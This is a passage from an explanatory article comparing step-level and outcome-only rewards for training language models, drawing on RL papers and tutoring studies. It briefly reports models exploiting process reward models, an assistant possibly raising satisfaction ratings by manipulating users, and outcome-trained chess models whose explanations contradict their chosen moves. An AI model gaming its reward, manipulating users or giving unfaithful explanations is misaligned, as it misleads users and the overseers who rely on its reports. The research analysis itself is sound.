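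In failed attempts, 8% to 38% of segments had raised the chance of success, so outcome-only credit would discourage useful work. It would less often reward harmful work, since only 1% to 5% of segments in successful attempts had lowered the chance of success. GRPO learns almost nothing from attempts whose outcome-only advantage is close to zero, but 3% to 17% of these attempts contained at least one segment with a nonzero credit.

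Some of these segments will be noise, because eight continuations get the direction wrong in at least 8% of cases. The segments were also coarse. The standard setup divides each attempt into four, and the last segment covers more than half of the response, so a good line and a bad one can easily end up in the same segment. I expect longer and harder tasks to show more wrong signs than grade-school maths, because a long failed attempt has room for more good work before the mistake.

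Training agents that act in an environment leaves more room for both kinds of error. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on training such agents, points out that a failed run may include useful exploration, such as reading a failing test, and that a successful run may include a wrong edit that the agent later repaired. Outcome-only credit discourages reading the test and reinforces the wrong edit. To address this, *TRIAGE* has a language model classify each action as decisive progress, useful exploration, harmless busywork or regression, then adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each role to the outcome-based advantage.

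### Step credit hidden inside GRPO

GRPO separates good steps from bad ones better than the ten-step table suggests, because it compares several attempts at the same problem, and those attempts often begin in the same way. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at 2 + 3x = 20 were correct, and each correct attempt had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose four attempts open with the line 3x = 18, and two of those reach the right answer while two make a mistake later. The other four open with 5x = 20 and fail. The line 3x = 18 gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 twice, an average of +0.58, while 5x = 20 gets −0.58 every time. The update therefore favours the correct opening, even though the grader checked only final answers.

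*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that this holds in general. GRPO with outcome rewards makes the same update as a method that rewards each shared stretch of text with the mean result of the attempts that share it. That mean is an estimate of *V*, and GRPO already samples the attempts needed to compute it. The proof assumes one update per batch of attempts and a common version of GRPO in which every token counts equally.

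When Sullivan and Koller trained a small maths model with six attempts per problem, 99.8% of the groups contained at least two attempts with the same opening, though sharing only the first word was enough to count. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens get credit based only on the outcome. In a long solution, few attempts are likely to share every word up to step seven.

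The hidden credit also differs from the formula above in that it compares *V* after a stretch of text with *V* at the start of the problem, not with *V* just before that stretch. In the ten-step example, even with plenty of shared text, the sixth step would get +0.307 and the seventh −0.349, but steps eight to ten would also get −0.349 each.

Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in this hidden credit. If one excellent attempt shares its opening with two failures, the opening can get a negative score, and GRPO applies that score three times, once per attempt. Their correction divides the score by the number of attempts that share the text. They tested it on a small maze-like task where the best path began like several penalised ones. In one setting, ordinary GRPO ended up never taking the best path, while the corrected version took it 75% of the time. The corrected version also did better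 in the other five settings.

### What outcomes can teach in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie make the most serious case against paying for step labels. They compare how many attempts a learner needs when it sees a score for every step (process supervision) and when it sees only the total (outcome supervision). They conclude that, if the data cover the relevant situations, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

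Their method starts with a fixed collection of *N* attempts, each with a total score. From a set of candidate functions that assign a reward to each step, the learner picks the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the observed totals. It can then use that function to score steps. The theorem says that, for any strategy the learner might adopt, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ constant × *H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*M*/δ) / *N*)

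The error is the gap between the strategy's true average score and the score the fitted function predicts. *H* is the number of steps, and *M* is the number of candidate functions. *C* measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, between how often the new strategy takes an action in a situation and how often the strategy that produced the data did. If the number of steps doubles while coverage and target error stay the same, the bound requires eight times as many attempts.

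*C* is the important part of the theorem. Researchers had generally expected outcome supervision to depend on how well the data cover whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder to cover than individual steps. Suppose the old strategy chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, the new one always takes the better action, and earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps. The new strategy takes each action at most twice as often as the old one, but it produces its particular sequence of ten actions 1,024 times as often. In this example *C* is 2, and the theorem doesn't depend on the 1,024.

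A function that fits the totals of all the attempts can't be far wrong about the individual steps in a way that matters. In one attempt, it could score early steps too high and later ones too low, so that the errors cancel in the total. But different attempts pass through the same situation with different beginnings and endings, so errors that cancel in one combination won't cancel in another.

Besides coverage, the theorem assumes that the attempts are independent, that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that each step's reward depends only on the current situation and action, and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

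The coverage assumption is hard to meet for language models. A language model writes text token by token, and its situation at each step includes everything it has written so far, so two attempts that diverge never reach the same situation again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that *C* then becomes essentially the ratio for whole attempts, which is 1,024 in the example. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about how much data outcome supervision or step feedback needs for a language model. This doesn't show that outcome supervision is worse, because standard guarantees for step feedback also depend on *C*.

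Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to learners that collect their own data. Given good coverage, the guarantee for outcome feedback is worse than the one for step feedback only by a factor of about *H*. But they also construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on *d* unknown numbers. In these tasks, a learner with step feedback needs a number of attempts that grows with *d*², while a learner with outcome feedback needs a number that grows exponentially with *d*. Each step's reward has a simple structure that a learner can exploit, but adding the two rewards hides it.

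### Cost and sound reasoning

Even where the theorem applies, it bounds the number of attempts, not the time or compute each one takes. If a task grows from ten steps to a hundred, the bound allows for a thousand times as many attempts, which would hardly be practical if each one takes an agent an hour. The bound may be pessimistic, though, and step labels also take work to produce, especially when people write them. For a maths problem with a stored answer, checking the outcome takes almost no work. The theorem also concerns what a learner could extract from the data, not what GRPO or other common methods actually extract. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie infer that if trained models do better with step feedback, the likely cause is a weakness in the algorithms.

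The theorem doesn't cover bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Outcome supervision gives full marks, and so does step credit based on *V*, because striking out the sixes led to the right answer. Only a reviewer or reward model that judges the step itself would mark it wrong.

Scoring outcomes would expose this particular habit if the problems were varied enough. For example, striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. But if a flawed method and a sound one give the same results on every training problem, scoring outcomes can't distinguish them, however many attempts are scored.

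## Experiments that trained AI models on steps or on outcomes

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. To find out how often the model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, they also had people read 200 correct answers from each version of the model and look for wrong steps.

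The model trained on outcomes wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. The model trained on steps learned to imitate the full solutions people had written for GSM8K. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer.

The two versions gave wrong answers at about the same rate, 23.5% with outcome training and 22.3% with step training. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers came from reasoning with at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the step-trained model. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote in its steps that "there are 2 days in a day".

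Uesato and colleagues then added reward models, first to choose among the 96 solutions and later to supply the reward in training:

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
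| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The outcome reward model reduced wrong steps surprisingly well. After each step, it estimated *V*, the chance that the solution would reach the right answer. It was trained on final-answer labels, without any step labels, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a bad step seldom leads to a right answer.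 An assistant, by contrast, may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

The experiment is weaker evidence for marking steps than it first appears, because imitating a complete solution is more like studying a worked example than having a tutor mark one's own attempt. The last two rows of the table are a fairer comparison, since both models began by imitating human solutions and then trained on a reward model's scores. Human step labels gave no advantage in this comparison. However, the process reward model was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, and it started as a copy of the outcome reward model.

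The counts of wrong steps are also uncertain. The 19.8% figure is the average of two raters' judgments. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a solution, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

### Using step scores to choose among finished answers

OpenAI repeated the comparison six months later with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels, and this time step labels worked better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, and models built on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

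The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each would score 0.82. If one step's probability dropped to 0.1, the score would fall to 0.08.

For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model's pick was right 78.2% of the time and the outcome reward model's 72.4%. The most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

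The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that changed only the labels. Having people label everything again would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model instead. It labelled the same solutions in two ways, once step by step up to the first mistake, and once with a single verdict on the whole solution. A third set of labels came from checking the final answer.

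Step labels produced the best reward model, whatever the amount of data. The single verdict came second and the final-answer check last. The gap between step labels and the single verdict shows the value of locating the mistake. The single verdict beat the final-answer check because the large reward model could mark down solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Step supervision had both advantages, but only the first came from more detailed feedback.

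OpenAI announced the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a safer training method had also improved performance. It added that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, which the experiment had not tested. Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions. They said they had deliberately kept reinforcement learning out of the study.

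Choosing among finished answers is easier for a reward model than supplying the reward in training. When it only chooses, the model that produces the answers doesn't adapt to its scores. In training, every update makes high-scoring solutions more common, including those that score well by mistake. The 2023 result is good evidence that step labels make a reward model better at choosing among finished maths solutions, but it doesn't show whether they also make it better for training.

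### Why DeepSeek trained on outcomes alone

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models while developing their reasoning model R1 and gave them up. They listed three reasons in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label steps at the necessary scale.
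- A model in training will learn to exploit a process reward model. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

They agreed that such models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, though, they found the benefit small compared with the extra computation. They also cautioned that their failure didn't show the method can't work.

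DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, with one reward for correct final answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the most common answer from several attempts was used.

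R1-Zero also learned to check its work, go back and try other approaches, though nobody had rewarded those steps. One would expect this if millions of attempts can make up for coarse feedback.

However, the reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, the developers first trained the model on thousands of readable examples and later rewarded it for keeping to one language. The language reward made performance slightly worse, but they kept it because people preferred the result. So even the best-known case of outcome training needed some supervision of the reasoning to make it readable.

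R1-Zero showed that outcome supervision can produce very large gains when a program can check the answers, but we can't tell from it how the same model would have done with good step rewards. OpenAI might know how the two kinds of reward compare, since it may have used both to train its reasoning models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) infers this from OpenAI's earlier research, but the company has not disclosed how it trained them.

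### Step rewards from an answer key

The largest recent gain from step rewards comes from a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained this model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.) They compared the model's calculations with those in the human-written solution, and the step reward was the share that matched, with a penalty for very long solutions.

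| Reward | Correct answers on the test set |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% |
| Steps only | 63.73% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |

The ten-point advantage of step rewards over outcome rewards is hard to attribute to feedback on where the errors were. The step reward gave partial credit, but as a single number for the whole attempt, so GRPO gave every token in that attempt the same credit, right or wrong.

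Partial credit helps most when every attempt at a problem fails. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a four-step problem and gets the wrong answer each time, with three correct steps in one attempt and one in each of the others. Under outcome supervision, all five attempts get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the best attempt gets 0.75 and the others get 0.25 each. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the best attempt has an advantage of +2 and the others have −0.5. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five 59% of the time.

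In Palandye and colleagues' sample of 45 problems, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. This conflicts with their abstract, which says that step rewards led to more valid steps. The step-trained model also wrote much longer solutions, with repeated steps and contradictions.

The 90–10 mixture did far better on this measure, with 60% valid solutions, and it lost less than three points of accuracy. The sample is small, so the gap between 22% and 40% amounts to eight solutions.

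### Step rewards from another model

Most tasks don't come with a worked solution, so developers have to rely on a process reward model's scores. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, tested replacing the outcome reward with these scores. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and rewarded each attempt by multiplying the scores that a 7-billion-parameter process reward model gave its steps.

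The smaller model solved only 31% of GSM8K, compared with 71% after outcome training, and 14% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 40%. The larger model lost less than a percentage point on either test. During training on hard problems, the scores the reward model gave rose quickly, but the number of correct answers barely changed.

Agrawal and colleagues got better results by using step scores only where the outcome reward provides no training signal. If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, their method is ordinary GRPO. If all attempts fail, it switches to step scores and credits each step with its own score and the scores of later steps. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

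The paper reports these gains as about 20% and 12% because it averages the relative improvement on each test. One test, the AIME, has 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer raised the larger model's score from 6.67% to 10% and counted as a 50% improvement.

The study also allows a rough estimate of how much of the smaller model's three-point gain came from crediting individual steps. A version that switched to step scores in the same way, but multiplied them into one reward per attempt, averaged 26.7%. It achieved almost two thirds of the gain with a reward that carried no information about where the mistake was. Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO and uses only outcome rewards, averaged 26.6%, so a developer could get more than half of the benefit by improving the outcome method, without scoring any steps.

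*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives priority to the outcome reward. It combines this reward with process rewards because process reward models can give high scores to solutions that are fluent but wrong.

### Good moves with bad explanations

In chess, a program can check an explanation as well as an answer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write their analysis in a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the model wrote whether the move captured a piece or gave check, how play might continue, and how likely the player was to win. Then it named the best move.

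They next trained two versions of each model with GRPO. One was rewarded for the quality of its chosen move. The other was also rewarded for each claim in its analysis that agreed with the rules of chess or the engine Stockfish, with more weight on the kinds of claim the model was worst at.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chosen move was the one it rated highest |
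|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, format only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96% |
| Qwen, outcome reward | 53.4% | 45 points | 72% |
| Qwen, outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 22 points | 98% |
| Llama, format only | 21.5% | 35 points | 98% |
| Llama, outcome reward | 54.1% | 73 points | 31% |
| Llama, outcome and step rewards | 54.5% | 29 points | 99% |

Outcome training more than doubled the number of best moves found, and adding step rewards produced almost no further gain. But outcome training also made the explanations unreliable. In more than two thirds of positions, the outcome-trained Llama model recommended a move other than the one it had just rated highest, so its analysis would be of little use to a reviewer checking the move.

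Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Adding step rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy only from 76.0% to 76.3%, but it raised the share of correct arithmetic claims from 66% to 91%.

The chess study rewarded the same kinds of claim that it later measured, so these measures are much like the local tests in tutoring research. For a more independent check, three language models rated the explanations out of five. They gave the step-trained models higher scores, by 3.4 to 2.6 for Qwen and 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama, even when Kim and colleagues matched the models for accuracy. However, the outcome-trained models in that comparison had not received the lessons in format, which could explain part of the gap.

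The outcome reward in chess was also unusually informative. It came from a network that estimated the chance of winning after the chosen move, so a move that wasn't the best could still earn part of the reward. A model with such detailed outcome feedback has less to gain from step rewards, which may be why they barely changed accuracy in chess.

### Paying for an answer only when every step is right

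Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested a stricter rule, under which a correct answer earns no reward unless every step behind it is also correct. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing how quantities, such as the number of elephants in one valley or the total number of animals in a zoo, depend on one another. A program could then check each step of a solution against the diagram. The researchers trained tiny models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data.

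The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations, then practised problems with 11 to 14 with various rewards. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, rewards that took account of the steps raised the single-attempt success rate by 4–5%. A mixture of 80% step reward and 20% outcome reward worked well, and the strict rule improved results further.

Like outcome supervision, the strict rule gives one mark per attempt and doesn't identify which step went wrong. It also makes rewards rarer. Any benefit must come from not rewarding unsound solutions, the second of the two advantages in OpenAI's 2023 experiment. A developer who can check steps but doesn't want to assign credit to each one could still use the strict rule.

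Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as successful only if its steps and its answer were both correct. An outcome-trained model's solution would count as a failure if it reached the right answer through faulty steps, so the improvement doesn't show that step checks produced more right answers.

### Whether weaker models gain more

The table below sorts the results by what the researchers measured, with the strongest models first. In each pair of figures, the first is for step supervision and the second is for outcome supervision.

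| Study | Model | Final answers | Soundness of steps | New kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | GPT-4, choosing answers only | 78.2% vs 72.4% | – | 72.9% vs 63.8% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70 billion | 77.7% vs 76.5% | Wrong step behind 11.4% vs 19.8% of right answers | No clear difference |
| Kim and colleagues, chess | 8 billion (Qwen) | 53.6% vs 53.4% | Move matches own ratings, 98% vs 72% | – |
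| Agrawal and colleagues, learned step scores alone | 7 billion | 92.0% vs 92.3% | – | 41.0% vs 42.2% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, learned step scores alone | 1.5 billion | 31.2% vs 71.1% | – | 3.6% vs 15.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.6 billion | 76.3% vs 76.0% | Correct arithmetic, 91% vs 66% | – |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 63.7% vs 53.8% | Valid solutions, 22% vs 40% | – |
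| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 billion | – | – | 4–5% more fully correct solutions on longer problems |

Weaker models should gain more from step feedback because they fail more often, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 2% chance of success, all of them fail 72% of the time, compared with about 0.3% of the time when each has a 30% chance.

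DeepSeek's early experiments fit this expectation. Outcome training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. But size wasn't the only factor. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in maths, that reached 22.3% on the AIME through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. DeepSeek doesn't say whether step rewards would have helped the models that didn't improve.

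Results conflict for the two smallest models trained on GSM8K. Step rewards raised the score of the model with 0.5 billion parameters by ten points, but raised that of the model with 0.6 billion by only 0.3 points. The second model was newer and had already been trained to write out its steps. With outcome rewards, it reached 76%, compared with 54% for the other model. Perhaps it succeeded often enough to learn what it needed from outcome rewards. The studies also used different step rewards, which Kim and colleagues added to the outcome reward and Palandye and colleagues used in place of it.

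*VeriGate* is more useful here because it put two sizes of model through the same training. Careful use of step scores improved the smaller model by 3.0 points and the larger one by 1.6. Relying on step scores alone lowered the smaller model's results by an average of 14.7 points and the larger one's by 1.0. Since the weaker model was more sensitive to step feedback, the quality of the marking probably matters most for weaker learners, which most need the feedback. Tutoring programs usually avoid the problem of poor marking because they have answer keys.

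A model's weakness also depends on how hard its problems are. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 46% of MATH problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model on 42%. On a harder collection, the figures were 83% and 79%. The choice of problems made far more difference than the choice of model, so even a very strong model could benefit from partial credit on tasks it almost never completes.

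### Transfer, larger models and agents

Most of these studies tested models on problems from the same source as their training problems. OpenAI's researchers also tested their reward models on 234 questions from maths contests and recent exams in calculus, chemistry and physics. The process reward model picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. In calculus, the outcome reward model did worse than the majority vote, at 69% compared with 80%. The outcome reward model seems to have generalised less well than the process reward model.

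The DeepMind study found no such advantage when it moved from GSM8K to the pre-algebra problems in MATH. Every version of the model got 60–70% of them wrong, regardless of training method. However, these models had to solve the new problems themselves, while OpenAI's reward models only had to choose among solutions that another model had written. Training that makes a model better at judging unfamiliar solutions may not make it better at writing them.

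DeepMind's 2022 study is the only direct comparison here that trained the model itself above 8 billion parameters, and it used imitation for much of its step supervision. DeepSeek's much larger run favours outcomes in practice, but it had no step-trained counterpart with published scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), likewise credits much of the progress in maths and code to outcomes that a program can check. It describes open-ended work and complex agent tasks as harder to reward, because they may have several good outcomes and their quality may depend on long-term consequences.

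Step feedback could matter most for agents, since their attempts are long and expensive, but good step marks are also hardest to get for them. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that research on process reward models has concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. When a system searches documents to answer a question, a step can be logical but have no support in the retrieved passages, so the reward model has to check both. Even accurate step marks can mislead. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), maximising total step reward guarantees an agent the best outcome only if the actions that earn the most step reward are also the best ones for the final result.

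## What is gained by checking more finely than the step

VanLehn's interaction plateau is the hypothesis that feedback on the inferences within a step helps students no more than feedback on the step itself. Most of the experiments behind it compare a tutor that asks questions, so that the student has to supply each inference, with a text that states the same inferences.

### Dialogue and text with the same content

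When Andes detects that a student has misunderstood a concept, it displays an explanation of about 300 words. Researchers built another version, Andes-Atlas, that covers the same points in a typed conversation. Where the explanation states that acceleration is change in velocity over time, Andes-Atlas asks what acceleration is a change in and waits for the student to type "velocity".

VanLehn reports four comparisons of the two versions. In the first, students learned more with Andes-Atlas, but the researchers had not properly controlled the content. The three later studies had 26, 21 and 12 students. Those with 26 and 12 students found no reliable difference. In the one with 21, students who read the text did better by 0.34 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

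*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments, known as the Why2 studies, in which students had to explain physical events in words. For one question, about a head-on collision between a light car and a massive truck, they had to explain which vehicle experiences the greater force and which undergoes the greater change in motion. Students typed a short essay, worked on its flaws and then read a model answer. The researchers had listed the points a complete essay should make, between four and five per question on average, and these points count as the steps.

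The groups worked on the flaws in different ways. Some students discussed their essays with physics teachers by typed chat, and others used one of two computer tutors. Why2-Atlas led the student through a chain of short questions about each flaw, while Why2-AutoTutor gave hints and prompts until the student stated the missing point. The rest read short lessons, which the researchers had made by turning the Why2-Atlas dialogues into prose, and then revised their essays.

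In the first experiment, 86 students who were taking or had recently taken college physics worked through ten questions. The scores below are from a multiple-choice test and are adjusted for pretest scores.

| Group | Students | Score after training | Minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 18 | 76.7% | 120 |
| Why2-Atlas | 22 | 78.2% | 160 |
| Why2-AutoTutor | 24 | 75.9% | 183 |
| Short lessons | 22 | 79.1% | 61 |

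The differences in score were well within what chance could produce, and an essay test gave the same result. But dialogue took two or three times as much work. Students with human tutors also spent about two and a half hours waiting for the tutors to type.

VanLehn later classed the short lessons as step-based tutoring, which is a loose use of the term because the program did not analyse the essays. Every student read a lesson on every flaw the researchers had anticipated, whether or not the student's essay contained it. The experiment is good evidence that dialogue adds little to a thorough explanation, but weaker evidence that marking steps works as well as responding to the inferences within them, because nobody marked the steps.

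Reading alone worked much less well. In the second experiment, 16 students who read passages from a physics textbook without writing essays scored no better afterwards than 19 students who received no instruction. The 32 who used Why2-AutoTutor scored about one standard deviation higher than the textbook readers. VanLehn and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier research, where tutoring usually beat reading or watching but seldom beat instruction that also made students solve problems or answer questions. Writing and revising essays may therefore have mattered more than dialogue. The textbook was also less coherent than the lessons and less focused on the tested problems, which could explain part of the gap.

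Circsim offers a cleaner comparison because it responds to each step. According to LearnLab, medical students used it to learn how the body controls blood pressure. In a typical problem, a pacemaker malfunctions, and the student fills in a table showing whether heart rate and other variables rise, fall or stay the same. Circsim displays a short text for each wrong entry, while its successor, Circsim-Tutor, holds a dialogue about the concept behind the entry. In VanLehn's summary, students learned about equally well from Circsim, Circsim-Tutor and expert human tutors, and less from only reading a text. However, the summary combines results from 1993 to 2002, so the groups were not all in the same experiment.

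None of these studies was designed to test the plateau, but *The Interaction Plateau*, by Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn, was. It made the comparison outlined earlier between human tutors, Andes and a reduced Andes that marked only final answers. The early results, from 21 students, did not look like a plateau. On a multiple-choice test, the Andes group, which received the intermediate grain of feedback, gained the least, and the gap between it and the human-tutored group was close to significant (p = 0.09). The Andes students had attempted fewer problems in the 45 minutes, perhaps because they needed time to learn the interface. With about seven students per group, the study is weak evidence about the effect of grain.

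### When dialogue did help

The Why2 studies found one exception to the plateau. Students who had never taken college physics learned much more from dialogue than from text when the material was written for students who had taken it. Once the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, dialogue's advantage disappeared.

VanLehn and colleagues suggest that a tutor can help beginners by supplying reasoning that a lesson leaves out. For example, one lesson states that an object's horizontal acceleration is zero because the net horizontal force on it is zero. A student who knows that force equals mass times acceleration can fill in the reason, but a beginner who has never seen the equation may be stuck.

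This fits LearnLab's explanation of the plateau, which is that good instructors place steps close enough together for most students to get from one to the next unaided, so breaking the steps down further adds nothing. But steps that suit an advanced student can be too far apart for a beginner, who then benefits from help in between. The point at which finer feedback stops improving learning would therefore depend on the learner as well as the task.

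### Whether small samples can show equality

A study that finds no difference is evidence of equality only if it could have detected one. VanLehn and colleagues calculated that their first experiment had at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, but the advantage of step-based over answer-based tutoring in VanLehn's direct comparisons was only 0.4 standard deviations. With 22 students in each of two groups, the chance of detecting a true difference of that size is only about one in four. An 80% chance would require about 100 students per group, or about 600 per group for a difference of 0.16. Adjusting for pretest scores reduces the number of students needed, but not nearly enough to make groups of 22 adequate.

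In the third Why2 experiment, for example, 32 students used Why2-AutoTutor and 30 read the lessons. The experiment added harder essay questions and a second round of tests a week later. None of the 17 measures showed a reliable difference, but the tutored students scored higher on 14 of them. On the first multiple-choice test they scored 72%, compared with 66% for the readers, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. So a benefit as large as that of moving from checking answers to checking steps could be reported as no difference. The 17 measures came from the same students, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the count suggests.

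Combining studies gives a more precise estimate. In VanLehn's 11 comparisons, substep-based tutoring outperformed step-based tutoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. If the comparisons were independent and each had about 22 students per group, the margin of error on that average would be about ±0.18, so the true benefit could lie anywhere from zero to about a third of a standard deviation. That range rules out the very large gains many researchers once expected from finer tutoring, but not modest ones.

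### Segment length in training

Developers have more freedom than tutors to choose how finely to give feedback, because they can divide a model's output at any token. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) credit each segment with the change in the model's chance of success from the segment's start to its end. They estimate that chance from nine continuations at each boundary.

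The segments don't have to be meaningful steps. For short solutions, the software ends a segment after every five tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, since the solution could easily have gone another way at those tokens. It applies the segment's credit only to them.

With this method, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% for ordinary GRPO. Segments containing two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than those containing five, and much better than those containing 100, which Guo and colleagues treat as close to crediting the whole attempt. This resembles the plateau in tutoring, with a large gain from coarse to medium grain and a small one from medium to fine.

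But much of the improvement over GRPO did not require segments. When Guo and colleagues kept GRPO's single score for each attempt but applied it only to the uncertain tokens, accuracy rose to 53.6%. That is almost three quarters of the improvement, without any information about where an attempt went wrong. With segment credit spread over all tokens, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the gains from the two changes seem to overlap.

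Estimation error helps explain why very short segments add so little. If the model's true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of about 0.17. A segment's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.24. If a stretch of text that raises the chance of success by 0.3 is divided into six segments, each raises it by 0.05 on average, but the error in each segment's credit is still about 0.24. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations from each boundary. Averaging over many attempts also reduces the noise, but the model still has to generate more text for every extra boundary.

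On longer solutions, finer credit seems mainly to have made the model more concise. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model using segments of at least 600 tokens. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens per solution, the model solved 73.6% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 62.0% after GRPO training. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the figures were 84.8% and 84.0%.

### Why a step is hard to define

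Segment credit works even if a cut falls in the middle of a sentence, because the model can continue from there. But a process reward model that judges whether a step is correct needs something complete to judge. Most developers split the text at line breaks or other fixed markers, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also treat the definition of a step as something developers have to decide for themselves.

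One obstacle is that the natural size of a step depends on the reader as well as the argument. An expert may accept in one line what a beginner would need to see in five, and neither version is wrong.

Splitting a solution in the wrong place can make correct work look wrong. Suppose a model solving x² = 9 writes "so x = 3" on one line and "or x = −3" on the next. A checker that judges the first line alone will mark it wrong for missing a solution, though the two lines together are correct. Similarly, a standard proof that √2 is irrational starts by supposing that √2 is a fraction. That statement is false, but the step is valid because the proof goes on to derive a contradiction from it.

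Code is especially difficult because its parts are nested and depend on one another. A line that opens a file may look like an error until a later line closes it. Zheng and colleagues point out that checking every line adds noise and breaks up code that makes sense only as a whole, while checking entire functions loses much of the detail that step feedback is supposed to provide.

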